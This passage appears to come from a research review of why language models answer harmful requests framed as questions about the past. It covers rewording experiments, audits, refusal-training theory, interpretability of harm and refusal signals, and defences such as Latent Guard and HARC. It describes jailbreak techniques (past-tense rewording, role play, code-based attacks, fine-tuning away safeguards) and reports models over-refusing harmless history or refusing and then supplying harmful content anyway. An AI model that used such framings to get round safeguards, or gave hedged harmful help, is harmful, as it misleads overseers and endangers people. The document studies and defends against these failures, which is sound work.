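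The sample was less broad than it looks, because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without a model. The other 47 did coding tasks. Even so, both groups could search the same web, and their results differed widely. People can evidently have access to public information without being able to find the relevant part, understand it and apply it.

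Answering questions on a screen also differs from doing the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to laboratory work with or without models, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. As a set, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

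So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues monitored 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage. Pooling the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and more than a doubling.

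Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations from that trial and found that the models often gave bad advice. The novices' lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

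None of these studies compared a historical description with a set of instructions. Their participants could use a model as a tutor, ask follow-up questions and get help when something went wrong. The results are therefore good evidence against the second premise in cases where a model finds, combines and adapts public information for a particular person, but they give little reason to worry about a narrative that person could read in an encyclopedia.

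### Whether old methods are obsolete

An army may abandon a weapon because it has a better one, but the old weapon can still be useful to someone with fewer resources. Lewis and colleagues stress that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might use it, since people differ in money, equipment and skill. The danger can also grow over time. A published genome, for example, becomes more hazardous as building an organism from its genetic sequence gets cheaper.

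Many old methods no longer work because someone closed the gap they relied on. If a bank has abandoned the procedure that a fraud exploited, even a complete account of the fraud may be of little use to a criminal. The danger depends on whether the method would still work, and its age is only a rough guide to that. A question about last year's frauds may be in the past tense, but the same methods may still work.

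The argument therefore holds for many questions about the past, including those about treaties, the causes of disasters and the general history of famous crimes, but not when a full answer would contain operational details that still work and that the person would struggle to assemble alone.

### Which topics historical framing exposes

In the 2024 experiment, past-tense rewording succeeded against most models on nearly every request about hacking, economic harm, fraud or government decisions, with up to 20 tries per request and GPT-4 judging the results. It succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noticed that it worked well when general knowledge was enough for an answer, and sometimes failed when the request was for a very specific piece of writing, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

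They suggest that requests about harassment or sexual content contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The 100 requests are also spread across ten categories, so each category has only about ten, and one request can change its result by around ten percentage points.

The difference might also come from what the requests ask for. A model could fully answer a question about how people harassed others in the past without producing the harassing message that a direct request asks for. When the request is for a procedure, the historical question and the direct one can have almost the same answer. Some of the apparent resistance in the writing categories may therefore come from rewordings that no longer asked for the harmful text, rather than from anything the models did to resist.

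The 2025 audit cannot answer this question, because Said and Sani report safety by topic only for all four time framings and both languages combined. The models gave safe answers to 33.3% of prompts on financial crime, 33.3% on social engineering (which included exam cheating and meter tampering), 35.0% on violence and 42.1% on information operations such as election interference.

An average of this kind can completely hide the effect of the past tense. Suppose that on one topic models gave harmful answers to every historical question and no future-tense questions, while on another they gave harmful answers to half of each. Both topics would score 50% across the two framings, although historical framing would affect the answers only on the first.

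The differences between topics are small. Judging by the published percentages, the audit had 20 base prompts on financial crime, 15 each on social engineering and violence, and 10 on information operations. The models gave safe answers on violence only 1.7 percentage points more often than on social engineering. That gives little support to Said and Sani's suggestion that developers have concentrated on physical harm and underestimated social manipulation.

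Said and Sani also read the 933 unsafe answers. The most common pattern, which they call "Historical Justification", was to present actionable content as an educational look back. Such answers are hard to judge because they are written as descriptions of the past but contain usable instructions. Said and Sani give no count for the pattern, and its frequency partly reflects the questions they asked. Questions that involved the past, either alone or combined with the future, produced 563 of the unsafe answers.

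### Asking for an explanation instead of a product

Jordan (September 2026) tested more directly whether refusals depend on what a request asks for, as part of a wider study of refusals, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, set aside the clearly harmful prompts, and retried each of the other refused prompts four times. Jordan kept those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

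Two of the six models, both from OpenAI, then labelled each prompt by what a fully cooperative answer would contain. They applied the label "operational" if the answer would provide something usable, such as a procedure, script or template, and "inert" if it would be opinion or explanation in prose only. "Operational" here covers more than specific instructions for causing harm, since it can include any text that someone could send or publish.

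Jordan had 265 of the operational requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and tried each version four times. The models consistently answered 263 of them. Even when Jordan counted every disagreement between the two judges against the rewritten request, the figure was 257. If the rewriting had made no difference, one would expect about 29, based on how often the models refused the originals.

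Such a large effect is unlikely to be chance, but it applies to a narrow group of requests. The prompts were benign or merely controversial, and all were borderline, meaning the model had sometimes answered them. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts met that condition. Most of the borderline cases came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and fewer than a tenth came from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol. The experiment cannot show what would happen with requests that a model always refuses, which probably include most of the dangerous ones.

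A model may also refuse a request whose answer nobody could use to cause harm. In another part of the study, Jordan asked for a single critical opinion about real institutions, using questions that Opus 5 had already refused at least once. Opus 5 answered these direct questions 29.3% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. When the models refused, they mostly said they lacked evidence, so a model may decline such a request because it would be guessing.

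The 263 answers may mean that recent models take account of what they would be handing over, which would fit OpenAI's move towards judging the answer. A simpler possibility is that the models have only learned to refuse more often when a request is phrased as a command to produce something. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because rewriting a request for a product as a request for an explanation changes its wording as well as its purpose. Jordan acknowledges that the study lacked the necessary control, which would reword each request while still asking for the same product.

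The judges also checked only whether an answer gave what the request asked for, not whether the explanations contained operational detail, so a model could have gone from explaining to giving instructions without affecting the result. The labels were uncertain too, as two models from different companies agreed on the label for only 75.9% of the borderline requests.

Jordan did not test historical framing. Doing so would help separate the two explanations, because a historical question can ask for an explanation or a full procedure in much the same form. If a model gave the explanation but withheld the procedure, the difference would be hard to attribute to tense or question form. The 2024 models often failed to make that distinction, and Jordan's results do not show whether their successors make it.

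## Why refusal training may not carry over to the past

A model may answer a harmful request because its refusal training never covered requests of that kind, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls mismatched generalization. It may also answer because the rest of its training outweighs its refusal training, which the paper calls competing objectives. Historical framing could involve either, and the right remedy depends on which it is.

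### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to understand many kinds of request that its refusal examples never included. Mismatched generalization happens when the model follows a harmful request of one of these kinds as it would any other instruction. Greater ability can widen the gap between the requests a model understands and those its refusal training covers. Wei and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2023 harmful requests written in an unusual text format. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, while the more capable GPT-4 answered about a third.

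Competing objectives come from what training rewards. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues used on GPT-3, the last stage adjusts the model to increase roughly this quantity:

reward − β × (change from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward is the reward model's score for an answer. The second term penalises the model for behaving very differently than it did before this stage, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. The constants β and γ set how much these two terms count. A refusal can earn a high reward and still be penalised by the second term if the earlier model would have answered. The reward itself can also favour answering as well as refusing, since raters usually prefer a helpful answer. Wei and colleagues argue that a bigger model or more data cannot remove this conflict, because it is part of what training optimises. They could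 not inspect the internals of the leading models, so they could confirm both ideas only indirectly, by using them to design attacks and checking that the attacks worked.

Researchers have put historical framing in both categories. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat it as mismatched generalization because they believe the refusal examples don't cover past-tense requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question as an example of competing objectives. Both descriptions are reasonable, because harmful questions about the past may be rare in refusal training and also look like questions a helpful assistant should answer.

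In a pure case of mismatched generalization, safety training has no effect on how the model responds to the request, and training on refusals of similar requests should fix that. With competing objectives, the model detects some sign that the request is harmful but answers anyway. More refusal examples would still help, but partly by making the model less willing to answer in general, so it would probably also refuse more harmless questions about history.

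### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that refusal data contains few harmful requests about the past. If so, models will also answer other kinds of harmful requests that are missing from the data, and a developer who adds examples of one framing will fix that framing but perhaps not similar ones. Outsiders can't check this explanation directly for models such as GPT-4o, because their refusal data is not public.

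Refusal training often works on requests that it never included, so missing examples cannot fully explain why it may fail on requests about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to earlier studies in which models trained mostly in English also became safer in other languages. They suggest that a sentence and its translation produce similar representations (patterns of activity inside the network), so a refusal learned in one language applies in the other. Past and present versions of a request differ in meaning, so their representations must differ too, and refusals might not carry over.

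Said and Sani's audit gives some support to the contrast between language and tense. Across all four time framings, the three models gave safe answers to 36.0% of the English prompts and 34.4% of the Hausa ones. Moving from the present to the past made a far larger difference. But the averages for the two languages are close partly because two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.1's share of safe answers fell from 45.4% in English to 30.8% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 37.1% to 44.6%. Said and Sani suggest that Claude may have been less certain in Hausa and so refused more readily. They report that only 35 of the 259 safe English answers became unsafe in Hausa, 18 of them from GPT-5.1. This must be an undercount, since GPT-5.1 alone gave 35 fewer safe answers in Hausa than in English.

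The larger difficulty is that a model must represent language as well as tense, or it could not reply in the language of the question. The past and the present would therefore have to differ in the part of the network that refusal depends on, not just somewhere in it, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure that. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity that plain harmful requests and harmless ones produced in LLaDA-8B, an open model. Used as a detector, it cut the success rate of past-tense requests from 50.3% to 8.6%, so most of them must have resembled plain harmful requests inside the model.

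The remaining explanation is that models have learned to treat a historical subject as a sign of an educational purpose. Much of their training text about past crimes and wars comes from textbooks, encyclopedias and journalism, which usually do have that purpose. If this explanation is right, models should refuse requests about the past less often than requests with other framings that are equally rare in refusal data. The historical subject should also affect refusals more than the grammar of the verb does.

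Said and Sani favour this view, and note that models from three companies with different training methods all treated the past more leniently. A shared cause such as pretraining text would explain that, but so would a shared gap in refusal data, if all three companies wrote mostly direct requests. Said and Sani go too far when they say their results prove that models assume history is harmless. The models behaved as if they assumed this, but they would behave the same way if the refusal data lacked past-tense examples.

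### What the future tense can settle

Questions about the future partly test whether refusals fail on everything except direct requests for help. If so, questions about the future should get around refusals as well as questions about the past do. Future questions worked less well than past ones on all ten models in the 2024 experiment, as judged by GPT-4, and in the 2025 audit they drew fewer harmful answers than direct requests did.

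Vague answers about the future cannot fully explain why future-tense requests succeed less often than past-tense ones. The fixed rule in the 2024 experiment ignored the quality of an answer, and it also gave GPT-4o a lower success rate for the future (52%) than for the past (73%). GPT-4o must therefore have refused some requests on all 20 tries in the future tense, though it would have answered them at least once in the past tense.

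The result fits badly with the idea that separate representations of past and present cause the failure. The future also differs in meaning from the present, so refusals should have failed for requests about the future too, unless the model represents the future as closer to the present than the past is, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion give no reason to expect.

Missing examples in the refusal data could more easily explain why harmful requests get past refusals more often when phrased in the past tense than in the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. That is plausible, since a person who wants help with a crime usually describes something they have yet to do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that models may judge questions about the future to be more harmful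 and historical ones more benign, which is the educational explanation. Both suggestions predict that the past tense will work better than the future tense, so we cannot tell from this comparison which is right.

Different models may also fail for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal training had largely carried over from direct requests to questions about the future but not to questions about the past, whereas GPT-4o was vulnerable to both.

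A better experiment would train copies of one open model on refusal data with equal numbers of past-tense and future-tense requests. If the copies still refused past-tense requests less often, the cause would have to be something other than an imbalance of tenses in the refusal data, most likely pretraining or the training that makes models helpful. The test requests could also vary tense and historical subject separately, since the existing studies changed both together.

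### Training a model to refuse questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training could close the gap. They split their 100 harmful requests at random into two halves, made 394 past-tense rewordings from one half, and paired each rewording with the same short refusal. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and tested it on the other 50 requests, with up to 20 tries each.

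To keep the model from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset. They kept the number of refusals at 394 and raised their share of the data from 2% to 30% by reducing the number of ordinary conversations from about 19,300 to about 900.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense success, judged by GPT-4 | Past-tense success, judged by Llama-3 70B | Over-refusal |
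|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense versions of requests it had not seen in training, so it had done more than memorise a list. When refusals made up 2% of the data, past-tense requests still succeeded 24% of the time. Even so, the model compared well with Llama-3 8B, the most resistant model in the main experiment, which had a success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%. Increasing the share of refusals to remove the remaining 24% made the model refuse more harmless requests, with more than a fifth of those in the test refused at the next share tried.

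Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so 0% and 2% are effectively the same result. The 47% for the original model cannot come from 50 requests, because every rate would then be an even number. That row probably repeats the result of the main experiment, which used all 100 requests. If so, the comparison is slightly uneven, but that cannot explain a fall from 74% to zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion say this experiment confirms their diagnosis of mismatched generalization. It shows that past-tense examples are an effective remedy, but the same result would be expected if the cause were competing objectives, because training on refusals strengthens a model's tendency to refuse relative to its tendency to help. The experiment also lacked a comparison in which the 394 extra refusals answered direct requests, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came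 from the past tense and how much from a general increase in caution.

The training clearly caused some general increase in refusals. Over-refusal was the share of 100 borderline but harmless JailbreakBench requests that the model refused. These requests cover the same topics as the harmful ones, but most are ordinary instructions, not questions about the past. After the heaviest training, the model refused 61 of them. Refusals learned entirely from past-tense examples had spread to other kinds of request, which is hard to explain if the model kept past and present too separate for refusals to carry over. However, a model that had become more likely to refuse everything would give the same result.

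The experiment does not show how the trained model would treat real questions about history. A student's question about why a famine happened or how a secret police force recruited informers is quite unlike a borderline JailbreakBench request. The model with 6% over-refusal might answer all such questions, or it might have learned to refuse any past-tense question about a violent subject.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar side effect in 2023. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, refused every harmful request framed as role play. It also refused a harmless role-play request and remained vulnerable to other attacks.

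### How training against over-refusal could teach that history is safe

Developers also train models to stop refusing harmless requests, and that training could create the very weakness that historical framing exposes.

The best-known test of over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. One of the ten types consists of 25 questions about historical events, such as why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. Röttger and colleagues call these safe "because they are part of the historical record". The test also includes 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, to catch models that will answer anything. The paper's example of an unsafe contrast for historical events is a request for help in the present.

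The label is right for a question about the invasion of Kuwait, because answering it requires no operational detail. But the reason given for the label is too broad, because a weapon recipe can also be part of the historical record. Röttger and colleagues thought it might be worth refusing some harmless requests with fictional settings to block simple jailbreaks, but they didn't suggest the same for history.

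XSTest is only a test, but a risk arises if developers train models on similar pairs. Röttger and colleagues suggest that contrasting examples may reduce over-refusal. If every historical question in the training data is safe and every unsafe question asks for help now, tense alone is enough to tell them apart. A model could then learn to rely on tense instead of checking whether the answer would contain anything dangerous. The developers of GPT-4o and Claude have not disclosed whether they used such data.

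A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the cue could be. Suppose the topic of a request makes it 90% likely to be harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that one in 20 harmless requests in the training data concerns the past, compared with one in 1,000 harmful ones, and that tense is otherwise unrelated to topic. By Bayes' rule, learning that the request concerns the past multiplies the odds by

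(1/1,000) ÷ (1/20) = 1/50.

The odds of harm fall from 9 to 0.18, so the probability falls from 90% to about 15%. If one in 100 harmful requests had been about the past, it would have fallen only to about 64%.

Training rewards predictions that resemble the results of this calculation, although a neural network doesn't carry it out explicitly. The example also suggests that missing refusal examples and a learned link between history and education may be two descriptions of one process. When the data contains many harmless questions about the past and almost no harmful ones, that imbalance becomes evidence that questions about the past are safe. Harmless questions about the future are probably rarer, so asking about the future would be a weaker sign of safety, which matches the test results.

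If this explanation is right, developers should train models on both harmful and harmless questions about the past, so that tense doesn't predict whether to refuse. Adding only refusals could teach the model to refuse questions just because they are about the past.

### How often models wrongly refuse history

Early safety training made some models refuse ordinary history. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, running with Meta's original safety instructions, fully refused 8 of the 25 historical questions. It would not answer questions that mentioned Hitler. Without those instructions, it refused one. GPT-4 refused none.

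Some models tested in 2025 still refused safe questions about history. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test similar to XSTest, with 25 new safe questions about historical events, and the researchers read the answers by hand. Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, fully refused 48% of these questions. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, refused 20%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused none. But DeepSeek-R1 also refused fewer of the unsafe questions in the whole test, 81.3% compared with about 91% for Qwen2-VL.

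Leading general-purpose models now rarely refuse questions about social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 on prompts drawn from Wikipedia articles on such issues, and found rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's models refused about 2.5%, including prompts about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Those refusals look like political censorship rather than caution about dangerous instructions, so training a model to recognise harmless history would not necessarily remove them.

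In August 2026, Jordan found that six production models each refused between one and seven (0.4% to 2.8%) of the 250 harmless questions across XSTest's ten types. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, lists the test as saturated based on results from 81 models, meaning that most models now do too well for the test to distinguish between them.

These low rates suggest that models will usually answer a simple question about a war or a massacre. They are weaker evidence of how models will respond to a historian who wants to know why a poison gas programme failed, because XSTest's questions are short and mostly ask what happened or why. If models have learned to treat history as safe, that would explain both why they do well on XSTest and why they fail to refuse harmful requests about the past.

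Hazimeh and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a defence against historical framing interferes with genuine history questions. Their full detector, ReFuse, adds a second classifier to the request classifier. They built it for diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill in many positions at once, so the second classifier can read the model's internal state at those positions before any text appears. On LLaDA-8B, ReFuse reduced the success rate of past-tense attacks from 50.3% to 3.4%.

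Overall, refusals on XSTest rose only slightly, from 12.2% to 15.6%, or six more of 180 questions. But the model refused four more of the 19 questions about historical events. Two other models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, refused four and two more of the 19. The samples are tiny, and the detector also targeted many other jailbreaks, so the extra refusals can't be attributed to its handling of the past tense. They do show that an average over-refusal rate can obscure a much larger increase on historical questions.

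### What o1's reasoning reveals

OpenAI's o1 models show users a summary of their reasoning, which gives a more direct view of how a model handles a historical request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the summaries from successful past-tense requests. The summaries described the requests as potentially harmful but often cited the historical reference as a reason to answer, and the answers sometimes gave more detail than they should have.

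This is the best evidence that models take history as a sign of a legitimate purpose. It also suggests that mismatched generalization isn't the whole explanation, at least for o1, because its reasoning did mention possible harm. The pattern fits better with competing objectives, or with a rule that permits historical discussion but is applied without checking what the answer would contain. Even a model trained on usage policies, as o1 was, can misapply a sensible policy if it considers the purpose of a question but not the operational detail in its reply.

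The evidence is limited because Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked at successful cases and did not count how often the pattern occurred. The summaries also shorten the reasoning, and the reason a model writes down may not be what determined its answer. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no such reasoning, so they may have failed for some other reason.

Said and Sani's audit contains signs of the same behaviour in models from late 2025. Besides answers that presented usable instructions as history, they often found what they call "Hedged Assistance", in which the model refused and then supplied the content anyway. In other answers the model withheld key parts but still gave enough to act on. Harmful instructions with no disclaimer were less common. A model that opens with a refusal has evidently responded to something dangerous in the request, so its safety training did have some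 effect. However, the audit reports these patterns for all four time framings combined, and a final answer shows less about the cause than o1's summaries do.

The July 2026 results for the GPT-5 family look more like the effect of examples missing from refusal training than of a general rule that history is harmless. Those models always refused one framing but not its variant, and such a rule would have let both through.

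## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model that answers a harmful question about the past may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. "Recognise" here means only that the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests in a way that could affect its answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell these failures apart from refusal rates, although they need opposite remedies. A model that fails to recognise harm needs more or better safety data, while in one that does recognise it, the fault lies in the step that turns recognition into refusal. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for separate signs of recognition and refusal.

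### Directions in internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. Such a list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If harmful requests tend to land in one region of that space and harmless requests in another, the arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group is a direction that tracks harm. To compute it, researchers subtract one group average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

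direction = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) ÷ length of that difference

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6), and two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average scores 2.8. A new request at (4, 5) scores 6.4, which is closer to the harmful average.

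Researchers can also change the model's activity while it runs, which they call steering. Adding five times the direction to a harmless request at (2, 2) moves it to (5, 6), the centre of the harmful group. If the model then treats the request as harmful, the direction influences the model's behaviour.

A second direction, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), so moving a point along it leaves the harm score unchanged. For example, a request could move from (5, 6) to (1, 9) and still score 7.8 for harm, while its score along the second direction fell from 0.4 to −4.6. If the second direction controlled refusal, the model would represent the request as equally harmful but be much less likely to refuse it.

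In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of open models depends largely on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger (2025) identified several refusal directions that work independently. Neither result shows whether a refusal direction also represents harm, although researchers had often assumed it does.

### Two signals at two positions

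Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers. The model has the full request available at both positions, so a difference between them reflects further processing.

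The researchers used requests without any jailbreak and sorted them by whether they were harmful and whether the model answered. The harmful requests it refused and the harmless requests it answered formed two reference groups. The researchers then checked which group the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused) resembled more closely at each position.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole input |
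|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal activity at the end of the request grouped requests by whether they were harmful, regardless of how the model responded, while activity at the end of the input grouped them by whether the model would refuse. They therefore took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

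Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A harm direction computed from one mixture of requests may therefore work less well on a category that the mixture barely covers.

### The reversed-question test

These groupings do not prove that the two directions do different things. Steering a harmless request along either one made the models refuse it, as one would also expect if both directions represented the same signal.

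To separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Because the correct reply to a harmful request is a word of agreement, a model that only became more inclined to refuse should move towards "No", while one that judged the request to be more harmful should move towards "Certainly".

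Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with two requests. When the request was to make a cake, the model replied "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was to make a bomb, the model replied "Certainly". Steering either against the harm direction or along the refusal direction changed this to "No".

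The refusal direction's effect on the bomb request is the most informative of these results. Adding more of that direction pushed the model from "Certainly" towards a negative word, even though that word now meant that making a bomb was harmless. If the direction represented harm, adding more of it should have kept the reply at "Certainly".

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal, and that it is an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. The test is still good evidence that judging harm and producing a refusal are separate, but the "refusal signal" may be closer to a tendency to use certain words than to a decision about the request.

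### What jailbreaks do to each signal

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on jailbreaks that used persuasion, fixed templates or strings of optimised characters. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some jailbreaks. In those cases the model apparently recognised the harm and answered anyway. Retraining the models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal.

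Studies of other situations have found a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that during long conversations, the harm signal distinguishes requests more reliably than the refusal signal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to software tools keep much of their information about harm but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of that change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B can register harm and still be persuaded not to refuse, which resembles what o1's reasoning summaries suggested about historical requests.

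However, some jailbreaks weaken the harm signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. Role play weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Rewording pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless requests, while the refusal signal stayed active. A method based on computer code weakened both signals.

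The rewording result is hard to explain with any simple account of the two signals, because the model answered while its refusal signal was active. Either that signal was too weak to cause a refusal, or something else also determines whether a model refuses.

Chua and colleagues also measured the harm signal during the first 32 tokens of the answer. For role play and rewording, it was now about as strong as in harmful answers to plain requests. For the code method, it was weaker but still present. A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it while writing the answer, after it has begun to comply.

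### A detector built on the harm signal

If the harm signal survives a jailbreak, a developer could use it directly instead of relying on the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that compares the activity at the end of a request with the harmful and harmless groups. If the request looks harmful, the system can block the model's answer.

Latent Guard flagged 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, flagged 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two were roughly comparable across the other kinds of jailbreak. A detector that flagged everything would catch every jailbreak, so performance on harmless requests also matters. Latent Guard did well at recognising harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

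*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* later reported even higher accuracy, with classifiers that separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything. A detector that combined several layers missed half as many harmful prompts as the models failed to refuse.

Such figures can mislead because a classifier may learn how harmful requests are usually worded instead of what makes them harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers of this type relied heavily on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. In one set of comparisons, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% once the researchers controlled for those patterns. Such a classifier might flag a museum's question about a bombing and miss a dangerous request in unfamiliar words. The reversed-question test gives Zhao and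 colleagues' harm direction some support that an ordinary classifier lacks, but the direction may still depend on such cues.

### Training the two signals to move together

HARC, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the model instead of adding a detector. It aims to make a strong harm signal reliably produce a strong refusal signal. The method trains a small set of additional weights, about 1% of the model's size in Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful request, part of the penalty that training tries to reduce is

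max(0, 0.5 − harm) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal)

where "harm" and "refusal" are the cosine similarities between the request's activity and the two directions. A request with a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it because the refusal signal is too weak. For harmless requests, any positive value of either signal incurs a penalty. HARC applies the same rules to the opening of the answer, to catch harm that the model registers only as it writes. Two further terms teach the model to refuse in words and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

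The formula trains both signals to be strong on the harmful requests in the training data, but it does not make either signal depend on the other, so researchers have to test whether the two stay linked on unfamiliar requests. Chua and colleagues found some evidence that they do. After training, the two directions were more alike in the layers HARC targeted, and prompts from the role-play and rewording jailbreaks produced activity more like that of plain harmful requests.

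They then tested four jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests each. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this harm score an attack success rate, although it is not a share of requests. The table shows the harm score and the over-refusal rates on two tests, XSTest and CoCoNot, before and after HARC.

| Model | Harm score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
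|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Harm scores fell sharply on all four models, and average performance on tests of general ability barely changed. Qwen 2.5 72B refused more than five times as many of the harmless CoCoNot requests as before, which is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' description of over-refusal on the larger models as close to its original level.

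Ordinary refusal training also explains much of the improvement. In a separate comparison on three of the jailbreaks, Chua and colleagues trained models with the two further terms but without the penalties on the signals. The harm score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the penalties reduced it to 0.120, so about 70% of the total fall came without them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was about half. The penalties also reduced over-refusal on XSTest.

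HARC was least effective against the code method, where it lowered the harm score for Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal but cannot create one. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. They did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked. Only the companies that own closed models can apply it to those models.

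### Does historical framing weaken recognition or refusal?

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested historically framed requests, so it is only a hypothesis that such requests weaken the refusal signal and leave the harm signal intact. Historical framing may instead lower the harm signal, as Chua and colleagues found with rewording. They think rewording had this effect because it made requests resemble educational content, and questions about history may also resemble it.

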